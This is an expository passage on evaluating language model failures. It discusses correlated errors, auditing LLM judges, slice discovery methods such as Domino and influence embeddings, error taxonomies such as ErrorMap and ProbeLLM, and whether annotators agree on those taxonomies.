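*Tempting wrong options.* Shuffling the answer options shows whether models prefer a position or a letter. Ali (2026) rotated the options for 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the models' results followed the answer letters rather than the questions, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. In Kohli's study, reversing the order of the labels changed the effective number of judges only from 2.18 to 2.15.

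Shuffling the options doesn't help if an option's content attracts the models. An evaluator can write new wrong options or remove the options altogether. Chen asked a set of graduate-level science questions without options, and every model still failed the same 12.7 percent of them. Models can therefore fail the same questions without tempting options, though this does not show that they gave the same wrong answers. A panel of five language models graded the answers and may have missed some shared errors.

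Another approach is to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are and subtract that effect. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this for every pair of 38 models, using the wrong answers of the other 36 as the baseline. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote in structurally similar ways on unrelated prompts still shared more wrong answers, though the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of about 0.2 in magnitude. This suggests that some shared errors come from similarities between particular models. But the baseline also removes the effect of any false belief that all the models have learned, so the method can't separate errors caused by shared training text from errors caused by tempting options.

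Shared training text is the hardest explanation to test, because developers rarely publish their training data. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from four companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172, which Fukui attributes to shared training text. But models that get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer. About 44 percent of these errors came from one question, whether a script is "used for religion", which people could interpret in different ways. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspected text and one without, and compare their answers.

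### Auditing passes as well as failures

Where possible, an evaluator should replace the judge's opinion with a direct check, such as running the code, recalculating a figure or looking up whether the agent made the booking. These checks need testing too. Chen found that an earlier program for extracting answers had misread long responses, which made one model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points.

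When a program can't check the answers, people should review a random sample of those the judge passed. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the judge catches 75 of the wrong ones and passes the other 925 answers, including 25 failures. A reviewer who checks 200 of the passed answers would find about five failures. Finding five would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 53 failures among the 925. That range is wide, but it would show that the judge's list of failures is incomplete. The reviewer should check claims against sources, because people can share popular misconceptions with models.

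An evaluator can also plant known errors and count how many the judge misses. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) did this with three judges and answers from three model families. The GPT judge caught 78 percent of the planted errors in GPT's answers and 83 percent of those in Gemini's. The Gemini judge did best on Gemini's answers, where it caught 91 percent, so a judge from the same family is not always the worst choice. Planted errors may be easier to catch than mistakes the judge would also make, so this test can't replace a review of real answers that the judge passed.

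An evaluator who knows how often a judge misses failures can easily correct the overall failure rate. If the judge catches 75 percent of failures and never fails a correct answer, a recorded failure rate of 7.5 percent means a true rate of 10 percent. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model it grades, since a judge may share more mistakes with one model than with another.

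Correcting the failure rate doesn't add to the list any failures that the judge missed. Before looking for causes, the evaluator should add the failures that the reviewer found among the judge's passes and give them extra weight. If the reviewer checked 200 of 925 passes, each failure found there represents about 4.6 failures. A group of three such failures may then deserve as much attention as a group of 14 that the judge caught.

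## Finding the kinds of input on which a model fails

After adding the failures that the judge missed to the list, an evaluator can look for properties that the failed items share. A *slice* is a set of test items that share a property and on which a model may do worse than average. Some slices are easy to check. For example, if the test data include each patient's age, an evaluator can compare failure rates across age groups in a minute. A slice is much harder to find when nobody has recorded the property that defines it.

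A well-known example comes from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. A model trained on them can learn to look for the tube instead of the lung. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested a model that recognised about 98 percent of collapsed lungs when a tube was present and 31 percent when it was not. The model therefore did worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Its average accuracy does not reveal this shortcut.

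*Slice discovery* is the automatic search for high-error slices that nobody labelled in advance. The full process has four steps:

1. Represent each item as a vector, called an embedding, so that similar items lie close together.
2. Search for regions where the items are alike and errors are frequent.
3. Describe in words what the items in each region have in common.
4. Confirm the description by measuring the failure rate on new items that fit it.

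Slice discovery needs results from only one model because it also uses the content of the items, whereas clustering items by which models fail them requires results from many models. Researchers developed most slice discovery methods for image classifiers, but the same steps apply to a language model's test questions.

### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much of the later work. For photographs, it uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".

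To find slices, Domino fits a *mixture model*. It assumes that each item belongs to one of k slices, and that each slice has its own typical embedding, mix of correct labels and mix of predictions. The probability of an item is then

P(item) = Σ P(slice j) × P(embedding | j) × P(label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ

where the sum runs over the slices. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating which slice each item belongs to and updating the description of each slice. The exponent γ sets how much the errors count compared with appearance. If γ is zero, the method groups items only by how they look. If γ is very large, it puts all the collapsed lungs that the model called healthy into one slice, however different the X-rays are.

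Domino names a slice by averaging the embeddings of its examples, subtracting the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and picking the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result. For a slice of dogs in snow, the subtraction removes most of what is typical of dogs, so the result should be closer to "snow" than to "dog".

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a known slice of data on which the model did badly. They created these slices by making a subclass rare in the training data, introducing a misleading correlation, or adding wrong labels. Domino found 36 percent of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23 percent. On photographs, Domino's top phrase for describing a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the type of slice.

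For slices caused by a misleading correlation, a much simpler method did better on photographs. It groups the items in a table by correct label and predicted label, without any search. This makes sense when a model relies on a shortcut, because most errors of one type then come from items where the shortcut fails. If a model relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, for example, the collapsed lungs it labels healthy will mostly be the ones without tubes. An evaluator can make this table in minutes, so it is worth making before trying anything more complicated.

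### Grouping errors by their training origin

A model can fail on similar-looking items for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". It counts two errors as having the same reason if the same training examples pushed the model towards both.

They measure this with an *influence function*, which estimates how much the loss on a test item would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Apart from a constant factor, the influence of training example z′ on test item z is

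influence(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L lists how the loss on an example changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss curves in every direction. H⁻¹∇L(z′) estimates the direction and size of the shift in the parameters when the training example z′ is removed, and multiplying by ∇L(z) gives the effect of that shift on the loss for the test item z. The training example helped the model with the test item if the result is positive and harmed it if the result is negative.

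Suppose a model has three training images and makes three errors, with these influences:

| | Training image 1 | Training image 2 | Training image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error A | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Error B | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Error C | 0 | 1 | −4 |

Errors A and B belong in the same group because training image 1 was the main cause of both. Error C has a different cause, even if its image looks just like the one in A.

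Each row of a real table would have one entry for every training example, perhaps a million, so clustering the rows directly is impractical. Wang and colleagues replace each row with a vector of 100 numbers, the *influence embedding*. In their largest image experiment, they used 8.9 million of the model's parameters, for which the Hessian would have about 79 trillion entries. A procedure called Arnoldi iteration finds the directions of strongest curvature without writing the matrix down. The researchers ran it for 500 steps and kept 100 directions, which gives the approximation

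H⁻¹ ≈ M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ

Here the columns of M are the 100 directions, and λ holds the curvature along each. The embedding of an item is

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

The method measures how far the item's gradient points along each of the 100 directions and divides each measurement by the square root of the curvature in that direction. The resulting 100 numbers are the item's embedding. Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and summing the products gives the approximate influence, μ(z′)·μ(z).

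K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the test items into K groups, a number that the user chooses. It assigns each item to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats. To see why this groups errors with the same training origin, let E(a) and E(b) be the full rows of influences for two test items. The influence of a training example z′ on the two items differs by μ(z′)·(μ(a) − μ(b)). This can't be larger than the length of μ(z′) times the distance between μ(a) and μ(b). Squaring and adding up over all the training examples gives

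‖E(a) − E(b)‖² ≤ C × ‖μ(a) − μ(b)‖²

where C is the sum of the squared lengths of the training embeddings. Two items with nearly the same embedding must therefore have nearly the same row of influences. The guarantee works only in that direction, so K-means can still separate two errors with similar rows.

A simplified case shows what the method treats as similar. If only the model's last layer matters and the curvature is ignored, the similarity of two items is

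(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

where x is the model's internal representation of an item, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p lists the predicted probabilities. Suppose the correct answer is the first of three classes, but the model gives the second a probability of 0.9 and the first 0.1. Then y − p is (0.9, −0.9, 0). Two errors of this kind multiply to 1.62. If one of them favours the third class instead, the product is 0.81, and if one is the reverse mistake, it is −1.62. The method therefore groups items that look similar to the model and that it gets wrong in the same way.

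### What the approximation costs

Keeping only 100 directions discards any influence that acts through the others. To save computing time, Wang and colleagues also estimated the curvature from part of the training data and sometimes used only some of the model's layers. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely exactly true of a large network. The method also requires the model's parameters, and tracing a slice to its origin requires the training data. An outside evaluator can't get either for most commercial models, whereas Domino needs only the model's outputs.

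On Domino's own benchmark, influence embeddings did better than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and planted fault. The researchers also looked for errors that nobody had planted, by searching for slices of at least 25 images on which a standard image classifier was at most 40 percent accurate. They found 25 such slices, including one that contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks, two classes that people would be unlikely to group together. To explain this slice, they looked for the images with the most harmful influence on it, and all the ones they examined showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. However, for simplicity they searched the test set instead of the training set, so the model had not learned from these images.

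An experiment with X-rays of hands is more convincing, because the researchers knew the cause of the errors. They added a mark, such as a stripe, to every training image from one age group but did not mark the test images. The model then failed on test images from that age group, and the method found the slice. About 80 percent of the most harmful training images came from the marked group. The evaluator still has to look at those images and work out which feature matters.

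### Newer methods

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, start from a network in which each item has a link to its nearest neighbours. The *compactness* of a slice is the average number of links from each of its items to others in the slice. If every item has ten links and eight of them stay inside the slice, the compactness is 8. The method gives each item a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

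Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where l is the loss on an item, q is 1 if two items have a link and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the balance between high error and similarity. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small.

Because this method needs only a loss, it also works on tasks other than classification. In a test on driving scenes, it found a slice on which a detector's score for pedestrians was 53.8, compared with 71.4 overall. The sample images from that slice were all taken at night. Yu and colleagues report that their slices are more compact than those of other methods, but this is weak evidence because the method maximises compactness.

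Their results on planted slices are better evidence, though they are hard to compare with those of Wang and colleagues. Both teams measured the share of the ten most typical items in the discovered slice that really belonged to the planted one. These are their results for photographs:

| Method | Rare subclass | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, tested by Wang and colleagues | 40% | 45% | 60% |
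| Influence embeddings | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Domino, tested by Yu and colleagues | 53% | 36% | 52% |
| Manifold compactness | 61% | 47% | 61% |

Domino's score differs by 8 to 13 points between the two papers, about as much as the advantage each team reports over Domino in several columns. Yu and colleagues did not test influence embeddings, so the table does not show which of the two newer methods is better.

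*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Researchers can overwrite one predicted concept and see how the answer changes. *CB-SLICE* uses this to find the concepts that matter most for the errors, and then clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts.

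Finding the kinds of input on which a model fails can separate failures that need different repairs. In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits. In one group of inputs, it misread the right-hand digit of 3 + 3 as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it correctly read both digits as 1 but still got the sum wrong. In the training data, 90 percent of the pairs of 1s were red, and the model failed on pairs that weren't. More varied examples of the digit 3 might fix the misreading, while fixing the error on 1s needs more pairs of 1s in other colours.

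The method can also correct a diagnosis that seems obvious. Konforti and colleagues used it on a standard dataset of land birds and waterbirds, and traced one slice of errors to the model's wrongly predicting "medium size", a property that belongs to waterbirds 94 percent of the time in that dataset. Researchers usually attribute errors on this dataset to the background, because most training photographs show each bird against a matching one, but the model was right on about 80 percent of land birds photographed on water. On four datasets, between 78 and 100 percent of the most typical items in their slices belonged to the known error groups, compared with 41 to 86 percent for Domino on the same models. However, someone has to supply the list of concepts, and an error caused by a concept that isn't on it may go unexplained.

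Ghosh and colleagues, who studied the chest tubes, use a language model to propose explanations. Their method subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. It then searches captions or medical reports for the 100 or 200 sentences closest to the difference. From these sentences, the language model suggests properties that the classifier may depend on. For each suggestion, the method compares error rates on images with and without the property. The method can also search records that accompany the images, and in mammograms it found a gap of 19.5 percentage points in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. It can't easily find a property that nobody writes down. For suggestions drawn from captions and reports, it uses embeddings to identify which images have the property, and may get some of them wrong.

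### Asking a person about a few items

Another way to find a slice is to start with one error and ask a person whether other errors resemble it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 answering that Montreal is further north than London. The model may associate cold places with the north, in which case it should also get the direction from Ulaanbaatar to Paris wrong. It did, answering "South".

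Their method trains a small classifier to recognise members of a slice. It repeatedly picks items for a person to label, often those the classifier is least sure about. The researchers tested this on a collection of online comments, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as the embedding. For comments tagged "disagree", the classifier reached 85.8 percent accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels (2 percent), which the researchers describe as comparable to using all of them.

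The experiment was easier than real slice discovery in one respect, because the method had to learn categories that people had already marked in the data rather than discover unknown ones. Accuracy can be misleading for a rare category. If 20 percent of comments belonged to a slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80 percent accurate. Results varied by slice. A few hundred labels were enough for comments that mention women or Christians, which contain obvious words. With a simpler classifier, results for the "disagree" and "sad" slices hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

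### Missed and false slices

Most benchmarks plant one slice and check whether a method finds it. But a real model may have several, and if the method finds one that nobody planted, it will be counted as a false alarm. To avoid this, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained models to detect squares. They deliberately mislabelled some kinds of training picture, such as those containing both a square and a circle, and checked that the models were nearly perfect on everything else, so they knew every slice on which a model failed.

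They ran four methods, including their own, PlaneSpot, on 100 such models, each with one to three planted slices. PlaneSpot compresses the model's representation of each image to two dimensions before clustering. They then planted slices in models trained on real photographs, for example by mislabelling all the zebras.

| Method | Slices found, shapes | False slices, shapes | Slices found, photographs |
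|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The drop is larger than it looks, because Plumb and colleagues used a more lenient standard for the photographs. They couldn't calculate a rate of false slices for the photographs, since the models probably had other weaknesses that nobody had planted. Wang and colleagues later ran influence embeddings on their own version of the shapes test. The method found 91 percent of the planted slices, compared with 85 percent for PlaneSpot, but 15 percent of the slices it reported were false, compared with 7 percent for PlaneSpot.

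All four methods found a smaller share of the slices when a model had more of them. Much of the trouble came from methods reporting two or three separate slices as one. An evaluator who assumes that each reported slice has one cause would then look for a single explanation that doesn't exist.

### Whether slices lead people to the right conclusion

Someone has to work out what the items in a slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student looked at 12 sets of 20 images and described where the model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

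The researchers then looked for other images that matched each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices, 73 percent were correct, compared with 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

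Students found the discovered slices easier to describe than random errors, but this did not mean their hypotheses were correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the student's hypothesis was correct 60 percent of the time, about the same as for discovered slices in general. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

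Plumb and colleagues explain how a clear description of a model's errors can be wrong. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10 percent. Since the model fails on every photograph returned, it looks as if it can't handle photographs of zebras with people.

The same problem affects a slice that Wang and colleagues found for a model that sorts news stories by topic. The model had labelled all 45 business stories in the slice "world", and the researchers suggested that it may do this whenever a story mentions a country. But nine slices, including this one, contained about 440 of the model's 475 errors and hardly any correct answers. The method tends to separate errors from correct answers because a confident correct answer has an embedding close to zero. Estimating how many business stories about other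 countries the model gets right would therefore require collecting such stories without looking at the model's answers.

### False discoveries

Searching through slices produces false positives just as trying many groupings does, but on a larger scale. If an evaluator screens 200 meaningless slices at the 5 percent level, about ten will look significantly worse than average. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of all items and each slice has 50 items, so a meaningless slice has five failures on average. The worst of the 200 will typically have 11 or 12, more than twice the usual rate. On 50 new items fitting the same description, the expected number is five again.

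Dividing the threshold by the number of slices, as with several planned groupings, lowers it to 0.025 percent. A slice of 50 items then needs at least 15 failures to count as a finding. This removes nearly all the false findings but also most of the real ones. A slice with a true failure rate of 20 percent, double the average, will reach 15 failures only about 6 percent of the time.

A more effective method is to use the first set of items only to choose candidate slices, and then test those slices on new items. With ten candidates, the evaluator divides the 5 percent threshold by only ten. The table gives the chance of confirming a slice with a true failure rate of 20 percent, if it is among the candidates.

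| Procedure | Failures needed | Chance of confirming the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 200 slices, 50 items each | 15 of 50 | 6% |
| Test ten candidates, 50 new items each | 12 of 50 | 29% |
| Test ten candidates, 200 new items each | 33 of 200 | 91% |

For language models, an evaluator can often write 200 new questions that fit a description, as long as they don't all come from one template. When new items are hard to produce, the evaluator can set aside some of the existing items at the start. *SubROC* (2025), a method for tabular data, searches one part of a dataset and tests its findings on the other. It compares each slice with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and mix of classes, so a slice doesn't look bad just because it contains more of a difficult class. It also applies a correction that limits the expected share of false findings and remains valid when slices overlap.

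*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares several corrections for multiple testing and favours one called alpha-investing. The evaluator starts with a small budget of permitted error, uses some of it on each test, and regains some with each finding. This works well if the evaluator tests the most suspicious slices first, because early findings replenish the budget for later tests.

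### Where a model fails and why

A confirmed slice shows where a model fails, but not why. A higher failure rate on photographs taken at night could come from a lack of night scenes in training, from camera noise, or from people mislabeling dark pictures. In another of the news classifier's slices, most of the 139 stories were labeled "science/technology", but the model called them "business". Many were about the profits and products of technology companies, so the labels may be wrong rather than the model.

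One cause can also produce failures in many slices. For example, the model that leaves out every minus sign might be tested on questions about bank balances, temperatures and altitudes, with 30 percent of the questions on each topic having a negative answer. An embedding of the questions' text will probably group them by topic, so the search reports three slices with a failure rate of 30 percent each, and all three would pass a test on new items. No clustering algorithm can make up for an embedding that leaves out the relevant property, so the search should be repeated with different embeddings, including one of the model's answers.

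A slice can be useful before anyone knows what causes its errors. A company can warn users about it or send those inputs to a person. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to decide which tests to run first after a change to a system built on a language model. *Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022) describes a cruder use for text classifiers, reversing the model's predictions on items in a high-error slice. This can raise accuracy, but it doesn't fix the cause of the errors.

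## Sorting failures by what went wrong

A slice search groups failures by their inputs, so it can scatter the effects of one fault over many topics. An evaluator can avoid this by sorting the mistakes themselves. Suppose a model's answers are 2 hours 10 minutes for a ferry trip from 9:50 to 11:20, 3 hours 5 minutes for a roast in the oven from 16:40 to 19:05, and 1 hour 25 minutes for a piano lesson from 13:35 to 14:20. The questions have little in common, but each answer is 40 minutes too long. The model seems to subtract the times as if an hour had 100 minutes. For the ferry, 1120 − 950 = 170, which it treats as 1 hour 70 minutes.

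### From single failures to categories

Thousands of failures are too many for people to read closely, so *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ErrorMap, a method that uses a language model to diagnose them. For each failure, ErrorMap gives the model the question, the failed response, any reference answer and up to three correct responses from other models. The model lists the steps that a correct solution needs, checks the failed response against each one, and identifies the first major error, because later errors are often only consequences of it. It then writes a short label for the error, such as "incomplete solution set".

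Next, the model merges the labels into categories. It proposes a list from one batch of labels, revises the list as it reads more batches, and checks for overlapping categories. Finally, it assigns every failure to one category. The procedure can run again inside a category to divide it further.

The researchers applied ErrorMap to about 7,000 failures, roughly a tenth of all failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. They named the resulting list of 17 categories ErrorAtlas. The most common categories were leaving out a required element (15.6 percent of failures), misreading the task (11.5 percent) and faulty logic (9.1 percent). On three difficult benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, about 44 percent of the errors had little to do with reasoning. Sorting those errors by the skill each question was meant to test would have hidden this.

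Failures on very different inputs can fall into the same category but have different causes. When asked for positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three orderings of 1, 10 and 10 but gave only one in its final answer. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient but none of the 13 inactive ones. Both responses left out a required element, but Gemini had already found the missing solutions, while GPT-4o described what the drug does instead of listing its contents. Fixing one problem would not obviously help with the other.

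The individual diagnoses are also less certain than the list suggests. A second language model accepted 91 percent of them, but a plausible wrong diagnosis could pass that check. When the researchers reworded the instructions and compared 100 examples by hand, a quarter of the new labels named a different error from the original.

### Finding where a weakness stops

A description of a group of failures can easily be too broad. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing failures with similar questions that the model answered correctly. The program writes its own test questions, some on new topics and some as small variations on earlier ones. For each failure, a language model describes how the answer differs from the correct one. The program then embeds the question and this description together, so failures lie close to each other when both the subject and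 the error are similar.

ProbeLLM uses a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of failures and set aside the isolated ones. For each cluster, it picks a few failures from the centre and a few from the edge, and pairs each edge failure with the nearest success. A language model uses these examples to describe the weakness.

In the invented example, an edge failure might be a question about a film that runs from 20:50 to 22:35, and the nearest success a question about a film that runs from 20:35 to 22:50. Both questions involve films, evenings and the same digits, so none of these can be the cause of the failure. The model fails when the starting time has more minutes past the hour than the finishing time, because it only has to borrow an hour in that case.

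For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failures on existing benchmarks formed two clusters with an average of 114 failures each, while ProbeLLM's formed 11 with an average of about 14. The higher cluster count does not establish that ProbeLLM found more causes, because it writes variations on earlier questions and so creates groups of similar failures by design. Models with higher error rates also had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86). The researchers interpret this as more diverse weaknesses, but a model that fails more often also gives the algorithm more failures to group. Across five models, 32 to 51 percent of failures did not fit any cluster and were counted as noise.

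### Writing an error pattern as a program

A program gives a definite answer about whether a failure fits a category, whereas two people may disagree about whether it fits a written description. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, therefore had GPT-5.4-mini write short programs, called filters, that each recognise one kind of invalid output. They sampled a model's outputs, found the invalid ones with a compiler or another checker, and grouped these by the error type it reported. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote filters for each group, and the researchers discarded any that rejected too many valid outputs.

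The method produced 20 filters for Qwen2.5-7B's outputs in MLIR, a compiler language. The three most active filters caught 51.7 percent of the model's invalid outputs, and all 20 together caught 74.2 percent. One filter that checked only for three operators that do not exist in MLIR caught 35 percent by itself.

This was the most concentrated result of the five models tested on MLIR. For the other four, the top three filters caught between 22 and 40 percent. Filters written for one model caught an average of 69 percent of that model's errors but only 24 percent of other models' errors. All five models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the method has fewer failures to learn from as models improve. When Gemma 3 12B wrote TypeScript, 95 percent of its programs compiled, which left only 25 failures, and the filters caught 4 percent of its errors.

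### Recovering patterns that are already known

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tests how well automatic methods describe a model's weaknesses, using weaknesses that were already known. The paper groups questions by existing labels, such as the school standard a mathematics problem belongs to, and counts a group as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of it wrong. It then uses four methods to try to describe the patterns, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely the best description matches each one.

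The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the failures and ask what they had in common. Its descriptions scored between 2.9 and 4.5 across seven combinations of model and dataset. A method that first clustered the embeddings never scored above 3.25. Descriptions scoring 3 often left out key details, while those scoring 4 were generally good enough to teach to users. Contrasting the failures with correct answers scored lower than the simplest method in six of the seven cases, though this method compared the two whole sets, whereas ProbeLLM compares the closest pairs.

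These scores measure only how many known patterns a method recovers, so they don't penalize a method for also reporting false ones. The known patterns were also topics rather than causes, so the experiment shows that a language model can often identify the topics on which another model fails, but not whether it can identify the causes.

### Whether failures fall into a small recurring set

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that most failures within one fixed use, such as reviewing contracts, come from a small set of recurring errors, though they accept that no finite list could cover every possible use. If they are right, a developer could remove most failures in a given use with perhaps a few dozen fixes. Their evidence includes ErrorAtlas's 17 error categories and a study of 14 models in which two error types, AssertionError and NameError, made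 up 86.35 percent of failures on HumanEval's programming problems.

Those two types are symptoms. On HumanEval, an AssertionError usually means that a program ran but gave a wrong result, which almost any mistake in its logic could cause. The label "arithmetic slip" would similarly cover a model that counts 100 minutes in an hour, one that misreads a digit and one that copies a wrong result from a faulty calculator. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of faults that users reported in open-source language models, avoids confusing symptoms with causes by listing its 33 symptoms and 27 root causes separately.

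The number 17 also depends on ErrorMap's settings, which allow at most 25 categories at each level. The instructions also call for general names, such as "Factual Error" instead of "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". So even 7,000 failures with 7,000 separate causes would produce a short list. A method with other settings can produce a very long one. ProbeAgent, a tool for diagnosing AI agents (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), generated 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, or one for every 2.3 failures.

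Arbuzov and colleagues go on to assume that the number of recurring types found in T failures grows no faster than

A + σ ln T

until it reaches a ceiling. On this assumption, new types become rare very quickly. With their planning value for σ of 1.85, finding five more types would take about 15 times as many failures. But that value is what ErrorAtlas gives if A is zero: 17 divided by the natural logarithm of 10,000. If ErrorMap's settings had led to 40 categories, the same calculation would give 4.3. A single total also can't show whether the number of types is levelling off. To find out, someone would have to count the types in samples of increasing size, with no preset limit. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had published such a curve, and that the counts depend on how finely researchers divide the errors.

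The filters are better evidence for a recurring set, because each one is a specific pattern that accounts for a measurable share of failures. But they support only the weaker claim that a few patterns can account for much of a small model's error on a narrow task. Even there, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's errors matched none of the filters. A filter also describes the output without identifying its cause, so the three invented operators could come from one underlying error or from three separate ones.

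### Do annotators agree?

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) rejects the idea that there is a hidden true list of failure types to recover. Evaluators can still test whether a grouping is reliable and useful, for example by checking whether different annotators, or repeated runs of the same method, put the same failures together.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 examine 1,546 failures by twelve models on mathematics problems in eleven languages. One category, "compositional collapse", covered failures in which the model noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Another, "reasoning drift", covered solutions that started correctly and went wrong later. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, nearly always these two, and the sorting program assigned each of those failures to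 whichever matching category it checked first. Collapse therefore accounted for between 26 and 76 percent of all failures, depending on the order of the checks.

Native speakers then judged 179 of the models' responses. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Sonnet 5 and the native speakers had a kappa of 0.93 on whether an answer was correct but only 0.09 on whether a failure was a collapse. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66 on the clear cases, so the category itself was usable. When Sonnet 5 received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64, which shows that most of the disagreement had come from the original prompt.

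Some of the collapse that Sonnet 5 attributed to the models' reasoning came from faulty questions. Two translations had left out a clause needed to solve a problem. In the round with this defect, Sonnet 5 reported collapse 4.2 times as often as the native speakers did, compared with 1.2 times elsewhere.

Annotators agree less when they have to infer what went wrong. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), which covers software engineering categories generated by language models, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. It tended to fall as the categories became finer, and was lower for errors in AI-written code, where annotators had to work out the type of error from the code.

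High agreement doesn't establish a shared cause either. In *CangjieBench* (2026), a test of programming in a little-used language, two models agreed on the label for about 99 percent of failures. But the labels included "logic error" for any program with the wrong output and "timeout" for any program that didn't finish, and both are easy to apply without knowing why the program failed.

### Does the grouping predict new failures?

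If a description of a failure captures a real weakness, the model should also fail on new tasks that fit the description. Huang and colleagues built this test into ProbeAgent. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the required report. ProbeAgent writes new tasks that also require a saved file but use different data and file formats, and a language model judges whether the agent makes the same mistake. If there are at least three new tasks and the mistake recurs in at least two-thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's behaviour. If the mistake never recurs, ProbeAgent treats it as specific to the original task.

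The judge has to look for the same mistake, because a file can be missing for different reasons. An agent may have planned the work and never started, or it may have tried to save the file and got an error. People who reviewed ProbeAgent's descriptions accepted 90.0 percent of those assigned to a failure and rejected 83.3 percent of similar but wrong alternatives.

Stringham and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses help people predict its failures. Twenty participants judged when to rely on the model for multiple-choice questions, learned the descriptions, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice, since the study had no untaught control group. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64 to 12 percent, apparently because participants applied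 descriptions that didn't fit.

### Does it predict the exact wrong answer?

A topic label can pass both tests. Annotators would agree that the ferry, the roast and the piano lesson are all "time calculation" errors, and the model would fail more new time calculations than other questions. Predicting the exact wrong answer is a stricter test. The table compares three descriptions on new questions.

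| New question | Correct answer | "Counts 100 minutes in an hour" | "Always adds 40 minutes" | "Time calculation" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 to 9:15 | 1 h 35 | 2 h 15 | 2 h 15 | No prediction | 2 h 15 |
| 13:55 to 16:05 | 2 h 10 | 2 h 50 | 2 h 50 | No prediction | 2 h 50 |
| 8:10 to 10:45 | 2 h 35 | 2 h 35 | 3 h 15 | No prediction | 2 h 35 |

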